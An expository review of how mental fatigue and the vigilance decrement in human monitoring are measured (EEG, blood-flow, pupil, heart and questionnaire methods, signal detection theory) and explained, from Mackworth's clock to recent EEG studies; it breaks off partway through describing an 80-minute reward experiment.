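# The mental cost of sustained supervision: what brain and body measurements show

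## What is measured, and with which instruments

Sustained monitoring means watching a display, a process or a stream of output for a long time to catch the events that need action. Air traffic controllers, control-room operators and the pilots of highly automated aircraft all do it. In an early laboratory test, published by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1948, people watched a hand move round a clock face and reported the occasional skipped step. Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues (2026), in *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, describe the test as a simulation of the long watches that British radar operators kept during the Second World War. Such tasks typically produce a vigilance decrement, in which people detect less or respond more slowly as their time on task (how long they have worked without a break) increases. Researchers have since added recordings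 of the brain, the eyes and the heart.

After two hours on watch, a radar operator may miss echoes that he or she would have reported at the start. The operator may also feel strained or show a change in brain activity, or the cost may appear only after the watch, in worse choices. These costs need separate measurements because one can occur without another. The neuroscientist Mathias Pessiglione showed an example in slides at the Collège de France (2024). Participants had trained on a demanding task until they started at 95% correct answers. They also chose between rewards, and about half of their choices were impulsive at the start. With fatigue, their choices became more impulsive and activity fell in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the side of the frontal lobe that is active when people hold rules in mind and override habits. Their task performance did not change, so a count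 of errors alone would have shown no cost.

### Workload, effort, fatigue and depletion

Mental workload is how much a task demands of a person's limited capacity at a given moment. The concept dates from the 1940s, according to *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, and specialists have never agreed on a definition. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) compared 68 definitions in *Human Mental Workload*. Many describe workload as either the difference or the ratio between what the task requires and what the person has available. Under either definition, workload can rise while the task stays the same, because the person's available capacity has shrunk. *Feeling the force* splits workload into task demands, which come from the task itself, and state demands, which come from the need to stay in a fit condition to do it and which rise with fatigue.

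Mental effort is how much capacity a person actually puts in, though in everyday speech the word also covers how hard the work feels. In *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) treat exerted and perceived effort as partly separable. They also distinguish effort from difficulty, since a degraded image may be difficult to perceive without being effortful. There is good evidence that people treat effort as a cost. In the N-back task, where a person compares each item with the one N places earlier, participants give up money and even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels. Researchers still dispute why effort feels costly.

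Definitions of mental fatigue differ in what they count as evidence. Hamann and colleagues describe it as a state between alertness and sleepiness, marked by weariness, reduced alertness and a wish to disengage, and reversed by breaks. Pessiglione's seminar abstract *Origins and consequences of cognitive fatigue*, listed under CNRS, defines it as an objective after-effect of exerting cognitive control, visible in brain activity and behaviour. An operator who feels fresh but chooses badly would count as fatigued under Pessiglione's definition but probably not under Hamann's. Here, the term means the state that follows prolonged mental work, as seen in feelings, performance, choices or physiology, without assuming that these agree.

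Depletion is the claim that this state arises because mental work uses up something limited, leaving less for later work. In *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, Pütz, Mertens and colleagues (2024) note two other explanations researchers have given for falling engagement: the task no longer seems worth the effort, or the mind wanders. A bored operator and a depleted one could therefore miss the same echo. *Brain endurance training as a strategy for reducing mental fatigue* (2025) allows for both possibilities by referring to a decrease in the "capacity and/or willingness to deploy mental effort".

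An experiment by Pütz and colleagues shows that these measures can diverge within one session. Fifty people watched fifteen gauges for ten nine-minute blocks and clicked an alarm button whenever a gauge reached either end of its scale, which happened three times a minute. Over the session, participants reported more fatigue, more perceived effort and less engagement, and their pupils shrank, but their response times did not change significantly. When the gauges moved faster and less regularly, responses slowed, while pupil size and the ratings showed no significant effect.

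For the last two blocks, the experimenters offered a bonus of 5 euros for fast responses. People responded faster, missed fewer events and had wider pupils. They also felt more engaged and less fatigued, and rated the work as less effortful, so invested effort rose while perceived effort fell. This recovery after 72 minutes of work fits a loss of willingness better than a depletion of mental resources, though people may hold a reserve that they use only for a reward. The steady response times are limited evidence against a decrement, because participants had practised for only two minutes, so continued learning may have offset some slowing, and because events were frequent, at 27 a block, compared with a radar watch.

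### The brain instruments

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp. These voltages come mostly from large groups of pyramidal neurons, the main output cells of the cortex, acting together. EEG follows changes within milliseconds, but the skull and scalp blur the signal, so each electrode picks up activity from sources several centimetres apart. Analysts usually split the recording into frequency bands and compute the power, or strength, of each. Theta covers about 4 to 8 cycles a second and alpha about 8 to 12. Many studies use the theta/alpha power ratio as an index of workload, although it can rise because theta power increased or because alpha power fell. Neither band is specific to one state, and Hamann and colleagues warn that many markers commonly linked to fatigue also appear with high workload, stress and drowsiness.

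Theta power over the forehead is an uncertain measure of load on the prefrontal cortex underneath, because many different arrangements of active tissue can produce the same pattern on the scalp. Source estimates usually place frontal midline theta, the best-known rhythm of this kind, in the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes and the anterior cingulate cortex, some distance from the lateral prefrontal cortex. Blinks and facial muscles also add large voltages at the same electrodes, and blinks overlap with the theta band. Hamann and colleagues note that these disturbances tend to increase as fatigue progresses, so a two-hour rise in "frontal theta" may be partly a rise in blinking unless the analyst has removed the blink signals.

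More theta need not mean a more burdened operator either. In *EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration*, Bodala, Li and colleagues (2016) had twelve students watch a simulated factory for an intruder. When artificial rain obscured the scene, frontal midline theta rose, and the mean response time was 3.65 seconds, compared with 4.6 seconds in the monotonous phase before it. The researchers interpreted the extra theta as renewed engagement. The sample is small, but it shows that theta can rise while performance improves.

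An event-related potential (ERP) is the average EEG response to a repeated kind of event, such as a tone or a wrong word. The analyst cuts out the stretch of EEG after each occurrence and averages the stretches, so that activity unrelated to the event largely cancels out. Researchers can then compare the height and delay of the remaining peaks between the start and the end of a session. They usually take a smaller peak as a sign that the person gave the event fewer mental resources, and a later one as a sign of slower processing. The method needs exact timing and many repetitions, which is a problem when a session has only twenty signals. Splitting that session into early and late halves leaves ten responses for each average, or fewer if the operator missed some.

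Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses the blood supply as its evidence. A lamp on the scalp sends light of two wavelengths, between 650 and 900 nanometres, into the head, and a detector a few centimetres away collects what comes back. Active cortex draws in more oxygenated blood, and oxygenated and deoxygenated haemoglobin (HbO and HbR) absorb the two wavelengths differently. For each wavelength λ the analyst writes

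ΔA(λ) = [ε₁(λ) × ΔHbO + ε₂(λ) × ΔHbR] × L

where ΔA is the change in absorption, ε₁ and ε₂ are known absorption constants and L is the estimated length of the light's path. Two wavelengths give two equations, which yield the two unknown changes in concentration.

With the lamp and detector 3 centimetres apart, the light used in fNIRS reaches about 1 to 2 centimetres into the cortex, according to Hamann and colleagues, and the method locates activity to within 2 or 3 centimetres. It cannot measure activity in deep structures. The blood response takes seconds, so fNIRS cannot follow a single decision as EEG can, and heartbeat, breathing and blood flow in the scalp all affect the signal. Studies also disagree on how the signal changes with fatigue. Hamann and colleagues cite driving simulations in which oxygenated haemoglobin rose over three to seven hours, another in which it was lower in tired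 drivers, and a 90-minute flight simulation with no consistent trend.

Ultrasound offers a coarser view of blood supply. In transcranial Doppler sonography a probe at the temple, where the skull is thin, sends sound into a large artery, most often the middle cerebral artery. Moving blood cells return the sound at a shifted frequency, and the speed of the blood follows from the shift:

v = (Δf × s) / (2 × f × cos θ)

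Here f is the frequency sent, Δf the shift, s the speed of sound in tissue and θ the angle between the beam and the artery. The angle is seldom known exactly, so researchers commonly report the percentage change from a resting baseline, which is valid as long as the probe stays still. The method can track every heartbeat and record for hours. It can distinguish little more than left from right, since one middle cerebral artery supplies most of the outer surface of its hemisphere. It measures the speed of the blood, which reflects the volume flowing only while the artery's width stays the same. A change in breathing can also alter flow by changing the amount of carbon dioxide in the blood.

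Magnetic resonance spectroscopy (MRS) uses an MRI scanner to estimate the concentrations of chemicals in the brain, including glutamate, its main excitatory transmitter. Hydrogen nuclei in different molecules resonate at slightly different frequencies, so the signal from a chosen block of tissue contains a peak or group of peaks for each substance, and the size of the peak indicates the amount. The block is usually several cubic centimetres, and the signal must be averaged over minutes to produce a usable spectrum. Of the instruments covered here, only MRS measures a substance that could be the "something" in the depletion claim. But standard MRS cannot distinguish glutamate that neurons have released from the much larger amount stored inside cells, and a higher concentration after hard work does not by itself show that glutamate caused the fatigue.

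### Eyes, heart and questionnaires

Eye trackers measure pupil size with a camera, often sixty times a second or more, although the pupil takes around a second to respond to mental work. Wider pupils generally accompany greater effort or arousal. Hamann and colleagues associate fatigue with a smaller resting diameter, though they note some opposite results. Light changes pupil size far more than mental work does, so lighting and screen brightness must stay constant. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* describes a study of the video game Pong in which, as difficulty rose, pupils widened up to a moderate level of difficulty and then narrowed, while scores fell throughout. A narrow pupil could therefore mean that someone has little to do or has given up.

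Heart rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the time between successive heartbeats. A common index, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. It typically requires minutes of recording and reflects the activity of the nerves that slow the heart, along with breathing and posture. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* mentions an experiment in which heart rate rose because people were squatting. In the gauge experiment, HRV increased with time on task, as expected with fatigue, and increased again when the bonus was introduced, although higher motivation should have lowered it. Because the bonus always came last, Pütz and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of time on task.

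Pupil size and heart rate variability (HRV) are hard to use for predicting mistakes, because the same reading can accompany either better or worse performance. Workload studies, which make the task harder, tend to find worse performance with wider pupils and lower HRV, whereas fatigue studies, which make the task longer, tend to find it with narrower pupils and higher HRV. Both patterns fit the idea that these measures track invested effort, which rises when the task becomes harder and falls when the person eases off.

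The NASA-TLX is a questionnaire on which people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the ratings, sometimes with weights, into one score. People report their experience directly, and the questionnaire takes only a minute or two. But they usually fill it in after the task, so it gives one number for the whole session and depends on memory. None of the six scales measures fatigue. The wording also confuses some people. In *Beyond performance*, a study of trainee pilots, nearly half of the participants read the performance scale the wrong way round.

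The overall workload score does not reliably track how well people detect signals. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) reports a 12-minute watch by 342 people in which the score correlated at −0.01 with the ability to tell signals from non-signals. In a 36-minute watch by 101 people, which required more thought, the correlation was −0.31. Ratings of one's own performance correlated more strongly with detection (−0.42 in the 12-minute watch, where high ratings mean poor performance), so people had some idea of how they were doing even when their workload score was unrelated to it. Bodily measures don't support the idea of a single underlying quantity either. The paper cites work in which reported workload and the readings of five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. Some teams train classifiers, programs that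 learn to combine such signals, but someone still has to decide which of these measures counts as the truth.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

Missed signals are a simple but ambiguous measure of cost. When the hit rate (the share of signals reported) falls, the operator may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by using the hit rate together with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-signals reported as signals. It assumes that what the operator sees at each moment produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies but is higher on average when a signal is present. The operator reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a cutoff.

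Sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Criterion: c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of the standard normal curve: z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. If, as is usually assumed, both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The criterion c is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between those averages, and a positive value means caution. Suppose an operator's hit rate falls from 90% to 70% during a watch.

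| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, false alarms unchanged | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Later, false alarms also fall | 70% | 1% | 2.85 | 0.90 |

If false alarms stay at 5%, sensitivity (d′) has dropped by about a quarter. The criterion c also rises, but only because the midpoint it is measured from has moved. The cutoff is still 1.64 standard deviations above the average non-signal. If false alarms fall to 1%, the cutoff has moved out to 2.33 and d′ has barely changed. The operator can still tell echoes from clutter almost as well as before and has mostly become more cautious, which can be sensible once experience shows that echoes are rare. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a study reports only hits.

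The d′ calculation is unstable when false alarms are rare, as they often are in monitoring studies. With 200 non-signals, a 1% false-alarm rate is two false alarms, and a third false alarm would lower d′ in the last row from 2.85 to 2.69. A rate of exactly zero has no finite z, so analysts must substitute a small value, and the result then depends on the value they choose. d′ is also hard to calculate for a live radar picture, because nobody can say how many non-signals an operator correctly ignored in two hours. Experimenters avoid this problem by presenting separate, countable events, but this makes the task less like the original watch.

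## Watching for rare signals: performance and brain blood flow

### Mackworth's two-hour watch

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Mackworth took up the problem in 1943, when British aircrews were failing to spot German submarines on their radar. Although the observers were trained and had good reason to try hard, they missed more signals the longer they flew over the Bay of Biscay, as *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts.

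His clock had a 6-inch pointer that moved over a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it skipped, and observers had to report each skip. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At those rates, one step in every 100 to 150 was a signal. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

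Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. After a half-hour break, people returned to their original level. In another version, people did the two-hour watch while also waiting for a telephone message. Waiting lowered their detection overall, but detection rose sharply as soon as the message came, after an hour, and encouraged them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, class the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so the ringing may have mattered more than the words.

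Later experiments confirmed the early drop, though its size is less certain. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1974 review by the psychologist Warren Teichner in which the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In an earlier review of 37 studies, in *Predicting Human Performance III*, Teichner (1972) found that the loss was small when the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, and larger when the signal involved movement. He attributed the larger loss to tired eyes. He also objected that most studies gave people too little practice and that few established how well they could detect the signal before the watch began. Because signals were rare, experimenters had to average results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the period when performance was changing fastest.

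### Worse detection or more caution

Mackworth's counts of detections do not show whether sensitivity fell or the response criterion rose. Researchers began to separate the two in 1963 and immediately disagreed. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more cautious, with no loss of sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who used a clock hand that moved continuously and sometimes paused, found that sensitivity fell, even in a forced-choice version of the task, where reluctance to report a signal cannot lower the score.

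Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that the result depends on two features of the task. The first is the event rate, which is how often something appears for the observer to judge, whether or not it is a signal. The second is whether the observer has to compare each event with a standard held in memory (a successive task) or has everything needed for the judgement present at once (a simultaneous task).

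Klein and Feltmate describe how Parasuraman tested this with sounds. In the simultaneous task, people listened to bursts of noise and reported any that contained a 1,000-hertz tone. In the successive task, every sound was a 1,000-hertz tone, and people reported the slightly louder ones. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, with about one signal a minute at the slow rate and two at the fast rate, so the proportion of signals stayed the same. Each of four groups did one task at one rate for three 15-minute blocks. People rated their confidence after every sound, which gave a better estimate of sensitivity than yes-or-no answers would.

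Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, which is consistent with people becoming more cautious. Sensitivity declined only in the group that did the successive task at the fast rate. A second experiment, with flashing lights, supported the idea that relying on memory contributes to this decline. Sensitivity fell when people had to notice that both of two lights had dimmed, which required them to remember the lights' normal brightness. It held steady when only one light dimmed, since they could compare it with the other. It also held steady when they had to find a small circle inside one of the lights.

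A larger body of evidence later supported this rule only in part. See and colleagues (1995) combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.71. Fast successive tasks with sensory signals showed a larger loss (0.72) than slow ones (0.38), as Parasuraman's rule predicts. But the largest average loss, 0.91, was in slow simultaneous tasks with sensory signals, where the rule predicts none. Only seven conditions fell into that group, so the figure is imprecise.

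Thomson, Besner and Smilek then questioned whether such losses of sensitivity are real. Many modern tasks are so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms. If people become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms barely can, so their calculated sensitivity drops. To test this, the researchers asked people to report words that named four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words were lures, names of animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers counted every response, sensitivity seemed to fall. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the lures, sensitivity no longer seemed to fall, but people still became more cautious.

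Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the theory and the method, and Klein and Feltmate objected that the argument leaves out much of the older literature. In Parasuraman's fast successive task, for example, false alarms were frequent enough to fall along with the hits. The forced-choice result from 1963 is also hard to explain as caution.

Lapses, periods when the observer is not watching at all, could also lower measured sensitivity (d′) and raise measured caution (c). Suppose an operator starts with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, then stops watching for a third of the time and otherwise performs exactly as before. Hits fall to 60% and false alarms to 3.3%. As a result, d′ falls from 2.93 to 2.09 and c rises from 0.18 to 0.79, even though the operator was no less sensitive or more cautious while watching.

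Researchers can detect lapses by varying the strength of the signal, since an observer who is not watching will miss even the strongest ones. McCarley and Yamani did this in 2021 and found more lapses and more caution late in the session, along with some loss of sensitivity. Other researchers applied the method to a large existing dataset and found an increase in lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. An editorial by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cites a newer paper by McCarley and colleagues that again found changes in caution and lapses but none in sensitivity. Lapses therefore probably account for part of what older studies recorded as lost sensitivity. We don't know how much, because most of those studies used signals of a single strength.

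Greater caution need not result from mental strain either. People often practise with frequent signals and then begin a watch in which signals are rare. At first they expect and report too many, but they report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that the number of reports tended to fall towards the number of signals. That part of the decrement comes from learning and would occur even without fatigue.

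### Blood flow during the watch

Performance scores cannot show whether the brain is working less hard as detections fall. Joel Warm, Parasuraman, Gerald Matthews and their colleagues looked for a sign of this by measuring blood flow velocity in the brain with transcranial Doppler sonography. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews summarized the results in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). Over a watch, blood flow velocity fell along with detections, and the drop in velocity was mainly in the right hemisphere. Velocity did not fall in people who looked at the same kind of display for the same time but had nothing to detect.

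Blood flow stayed stable in the control participants, who viewed the screen passively, which ties the decline to the work of watching for signals rather than to sitting still in front of a dull screen. The difference between hemispheres also fits a meta-analysis of brain imaging, cited by Klein and Feltmate, which found that the regions supporting vigilant attention are mainly on the right.

Hitchcock, Warm and colleagues (2003) varied how much watching people had to do. Participants monitored a simulated air traffic control display for 40 minutes and looked for aircraft on a collision course. Some received cues that a signal was about to appear, which were 100%, 80% or 40% reliable, and others received none. Detection and right-hemisphere blood flow held up best with perfectly reliable cues and declined most without any. With a reliable cue, a person can relax until it comes. Since everyone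 watched the same display for the same time, the need to keep watching appears to cause the decline in blood flow.

The team also collected NASA-TLX ratings, and people who had done little except look at a screen rated their workload towards the upper end of the scale. Mental demand and frustration contributed most. These ratings were a large part of the case for calling such tasks hard work. Many psychologists had considered them undemanding, with too little stimulation to keep people alert.

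The ratings show that people find a watch unpleasant and taxing. They are weaker evidence about why people miss signals, because the overall score was unrelated to detection in the 12-minute watch described earlier. A bored person would report frustration too, and forcing oneself to attend to something dull may feel demanding even if the judgements are easy.

### Four explanations and what the blood flow can decide

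Warm and Parasuraman argue that the decrement occurs because observers must make judgements without rest, which uses up their attentional capacity faster than they can restore it. If so, the decrement should be steeper on more demanding tasks, as Parasuraman found for fast tasks that load memory. The blood flow results also fit this explanation, because velocity declined only in people doing the task, and declined less when cues made it easier.

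Even so, the step from blood flow to a resource is an inference. Active cortex draws in more blood, so a brain straining to keep up might be expected to show a rise. Under resource theory, the decline must mean that capacity is running down, but it would look the same if people had stopped trying as hard. Sharpe and Tyndall note in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that the theory also does not fully explain why the decrement begins so soon or why short breaks and changes of task reverse it. Mackworth's telephone message is hard to reconcile with the theory for a similar reason, since a phone call should not restore a depleted resource.

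Underload theories predict nearly the opposite, because they hold that the task gives people too little to do, so that alertness drops, or responding becomes automatic and the mind wanders. The simplest version, in which lack of stimulation lowers alertness, fits the blood flow data poorly. Passive viewers had even less to do than the observers, yet their blood flow stayed level. Reliable cues also made the watch easier, which under this theory should have increased the decline, but they reduced it.

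Mind wandering does better on this test, because people without a task can't drift off it. For *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) gave 310 students a ten-minute online task in which digits flashed up one at a time. The students pressed a key for every digit except 3, and 15 times they rated their attention from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). Between the first and last thirds of the session, accuracy fell by 6.9% and the average rating rose from about 1.4 to 1.8. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two rates of change.

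Such a correlation is substantial, but it cannot show which change caused the other. Students who noticed their mistakes may have rated their attention lower because of them. At 1.8, the average student was still close to fully on task. The test also differs from a radar watch, since people respond about every second or two and must hold back when the rare event appears. Shalev considers it an open question whether declines over minutes and declines over an hour are the same phenomenon.

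Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined ideas from both sides in 2015. In their view, the total resource stays constant during a watch. People's thoughts drift towards their own concerns by default, and keeping them on the task takes executive control, the ability to keep attention on a chosen goal. As control weakens with time, more of the resource goes to unrelated thoughts. Mind wandering should therefore rise as performance falls, as it did among Schwartzman's students. Anything that brings the goal back to mind should also help quickly, which fits the telephone message result well.

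Whether the blood flow result is consistent with the theory depends on what blood velocity in the artery reflects. If velocity tracks the total resource, which is constant under the theory, it should stay level, so the observed decline counts against the theory. If velocity tracks control, or the share of attention that reaches the display, the theory predicts a decline, except in passive viewers, who have no goal to maintain. Doppler readings are too coarse to show which of these velocity tracks.

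Kurzban and colleagues (2013) reject the idea of a failing capacity. They propose that the mind keeps comparing the value of the current task with the value of the alternatives, and that the feeling of effort is how people experience the value of what they give up. During a dull watch, that value comes to exceed the benefit of attending, and people shift their attention elsewhere. On this account, a better reason to attend should restore performance even late in a session, as the bonus did after 72 minutes in the gauge experiment by Pütz and colleagues, described earlier.

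The opportunity-cost account also fits the fall in blood flow, since people who withdraw effort should need less blood in the regions that do the work. It fits the results for passive viewers, who can already think about whatever they like, and for people given reliable cues, who are free to do so between signals. The blood flow studies are therefore evidence against simple drowsiness, but they do not distinguish depletion from failing control or a change of priorities. A better test would be to measure blood flow while offering a large reward near the end of a watch. If a resource has been depleted, velocity should stay low or recover only briefly. Under the opportunity-cost account, it should rise for as long as the reward makes the task worthwhile. EEG studies have used rewards in similar tests.

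### Is there a biological limit?

Sharpe and Tyndall argued in 2025 that perfect vigilance, meaning unbroken awareness of one's surroundings, is impossible for any human, and that the search for the right psychological mechanism misses this more basic limit. They base this partly on brain rhythms, with perception sharpening and fading several times a second. They add that the networks active in mind wandering also serve memory and creative thought, and that the chemical systems behind alertness naturally fluctuate. They also cite applied work in which lifeguards' detection of drowning swimmers dropped within ten minutes, regardless of experience.

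They also address apparent exceptions such as elite soldiers, experienced meditators and people who take the stimulant modafinil. They think these people manage their attention better but still have lapses. They conclude that designers should stop relying on training or willpower and give routine monitoring to machines.

The claim that nobody attends perfectly, however motivated, is easy to accept, but it explains little about the decrement. A rhythm that dips several times a second dips as often in the first minute of a watch as in the last, so it would cause occasional misses throughout but no decline. A decline requires some process that changes over minutes. Sharpe and Tyndall come closest to proposing one when they suggest that individual nerve cells tire and need periodic recovery, but they don't show that this fatigue follows the time course of missed signals. Their claim about perfection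 also leaves open how much of the usual loss motivation could recover.

A year later, Sharpe was more cautious. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) say it is an open empirical question whether a hard limit exists, and suggest that the contrast between hard and soft limits may be too simple. They accept that motivation has a real but modest effect, and that experienced operators can sometimes compensate in ways that laboratory tasks do not capture. They still argue that if better strategies could reliably prevent the decrement, decades of field studies would look different.

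Sharpe and colleagues cite a review of occupational studies in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes, often with effect sizes (partial eta squared) above 0.70. They take this to mean that time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance. But partial eta squared leaves out variation due to the other factors in an analysis, which in repeated testing normally includes stable differences between people. A value of 0.70 shows that the decline was consistent, but not that time on task explains 70% of the overall variation in performance or that the decline was large enough to matter on the job.

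The main evidence against a fixed limit comes from studies of motivation, and the 2026 editorial by Lupiáñez and colleagues relies on it. They cite experiments by Drody and colleagues, and a study of students by Schwartzman and colleagues, as showing that greater motivation and interest reduce the decline. This somewhat overstates the student study, which asked participants to rate their motivation after the task but did not try to change it. Motivated students showed smaller increases in mind wandering and in the variability of their response times, but their loss of accuracy was not significantly smaller.

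The editorial attributes the continuing dispute partly to language and measurement. Researchers use "vigilance" to mean alertness, sustained attention or arousal, so two teams can disagree while studying different things. Researchers can also learn little about the process behind a miss from overall detection rates, the most common measure. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains the data, and that attentional control, motivation, opportunity cost, mind wandering and the limits of the nervous system act together. Their conclusion is notable because one of them, Smilek, helped devise the failing-control account.

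A combined explanation is plausible because caution, lapses and lost sensitivity respond to different features of a task. But a model with five interacting causes will fit almost any result unless its proponents state beforehand which cause should matter most in each task. Teichner pointed out this risk in 1972, when he complained that every major theory could already account for the decrement.

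## EEG during hours of continuous attention

Doppler readings show that blood flow velocity falls during a watch. EEG can show how the brain's response to each event changes, which Doppler cannot. Researchers have recorded EEG in sessions of 40 minutes to four hours, mostly with tasks that kept people busier than a radar watch would.

### Theta and alpha as time on task grows

Boksem, Meijman and Lorist (2005), in *Effects of mental fatigue on attention*, had 17 people aged 18 to 26 work for three hours without a rest. Pairs of letters appeared a little over a second apart, each pair for a twentieth of a second. People held two target letters in mind and lifted a finger whenever one of them appeared on the diagonal that a cue had marked as relevant, which happened in a quarter of the displays. The experimenters collected everyone's watches and said only that the session would end by six in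 the evening.

Between the first and last 45 minutes, aversion to continuing rose from 1.0 to 8.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, misses rose from 11.5% to 19.7%, and false alarms rose from 1.5% to 2.1%. The average error rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.4 at the start and 2.9 at the end. Greater caution or periods of not watching cannot explain this drop, because either would have lowered false alarms. Forgetting may account for part of it, since people said they sometimes lost track of the letters or the diagonal. The team discarded blocks with accuracy below 45%, about 3 of the 50 per person, but blocks with milder confusion would have stayed in the data.

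Theta power rose by a similar amount at all the electrodes analysed, although it was strongest along the midline at the front and centre of the head. Power in the lower alpha band (7.5 to 10 cycles a second) rose most over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. The reported F statistics imply a partial eta squared of 0.38 for theta and 0.69 for lower alpha. These values measure how consistent the changes were across people, not how large they were. Power in the faster beta band (12.5 to 30 cycles a second) rose by 17%, possibly because muscles in the face and scalp had tensed.

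Wascher, Rasch and colleagues (2014), in *Frontal theta activity reflects distinct aspects of mental fatigue*, extended the session to four hours. In their task, the position of a stimulus could match or conflict with the correct response. Errors and frontal theta power increased throughout the session, whereas alpha power rose quickly and reached its maximum after one hour. Theta therefore followed errors more closely than alpha did. However, theta and errors would appear related simply because both rose over the four hours, even if neither affected the other.

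Tran and colleagues (2020) pooled 21 studies of healthy adults doing mentally tiring tasks and expressed the EEG changes in standard deviations (g). Theta rose by 1.03 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.60) and alpha by 0.85 (0.47 to 1.43), both large effects by the usual convention. Changes in beta and in the slow delta band were small to moderate. Theta rose by more than one standard deviation at frontal, central and posterior sites, while alpha rose moderately at central and posterior sites. Theta tends to rise with fatigue, but not only at the front of the head, which is another reason to doubt that the rise reflects strain on the prefrontal cortex.

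These group averages don't show whether the people whose rhythms change most also make the most errors. Boksem and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.44 between the rise in lower alpha and the rise in aversion, but gave no such figure for errors. If the correlation was calculated from one value per person, its 95% confidence interval is about −0.05 to 0.76.

Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy and Motivation, Rather Than Fatigue, Drive Age‐Related Differences in Sustained Attention*, tested the link to errors directly. They recorded EEG from 18 young adults (mean age 22.6) and 16 older adults (mean age 66.5). For about 45 minutes, participants clicked a mouse button for every digit except 3 and 6. Alpha power before each digit rose over the session, as did ratings of fatigue and mind wandering. Errors did not increase, and responses became slightly faster.

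The rise in a person's alpha power did not predict changes in their fatigue, mind wandering, errors or speed. However, with 34 participants, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and there was little decline in performance to predict. Participants could rest as long as they liked between blocks of just over five minutes, which may have protected their performance. Still, alpha rose while performance held steady, so a monitoring system that treated rising alpha as a sign of failing attention would have raised a false alarm.

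### The ambiguity of theta and the theta/alpha ratio

Frontal theta also rises when a task becomes harder, for instance when people hold more items in mind, so a rise alone does not show whether the work has become more demanding or the person has tired. An experimenter can rule out the first explanation by keeping the difficulty constant, but in a control room, traffic may pick up in the same hour that the operator tires.

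Researchers interpret the rise in different ways, even when task difficulty stays constant. Wascher and colleagues suggest that it may reflect extra effort to keep performance high. Boksem and colleagues link it to falling arousal, or drowsiness, and point out that caffeine lowers both theta and lower alpha. Researchers cannot tell from good performance alone which explanation is right, because people may do well either because the task is easy or because they are working hard. Both explanations can also be true at once, if staying awake has itself become an effort.

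Dividing theta by alpha does not remove the ambiguity. The ratio is meant to rise with workload because harder tasks tend to raise theta and lower alpha. But time on task tends to raise both, so the ratio can rise or fall depending on which increases by the larger proportion, as the invented values below illustrate.

| | Theta | Alpha | Theta/alpha ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
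| Harder task, person still fresh | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Original task, after hours of work | 12 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Harder task, after hours of work | 14.4 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Theta falls, alpha unchanged | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |

After hours of the original task, the ratio of theta to alpha has fallen from 1.0 to 0.8, although both rhythms have risen. An analyst who used the ratio to measure workload would conclude that the task had become easier. The ratio also falls to 0.8 when theta falls and alpha stays the same. When the task becomes harder, the ratio reaches 1.5 in a fresh person but only 1.2 in a tired one, so the same work appears to burden the tired person less.

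The ratio can change direction within a session. In the four-hour recordings, alpha peaked after an hour while theta continued to rise. Suppose both start at 10, alpha reaches 15 after one hour and stays there, and theta reaches 11 after one hour and 14 after four. The ratio of theta to alpha drops from 1.0 to 0.73 and then climbs to 0.93, although errors increase the whole time. Reporting theta and alpha separately avoids this problem but doesn't explain what the rise in theta means.

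### A reward after an hour

Reteig, van den Brink and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining attention for a prolonged period of time increases temporal variability*, tested whether a late reward could reverse the decline in performance during an 80-minute task without breaks. They analysed data from 21 people, who watched a stream of lines, one every two seconds, for the one in five that was shorter. The experimenters set the length of the short lines for each person so that everyone began by detecting about 80% of them.

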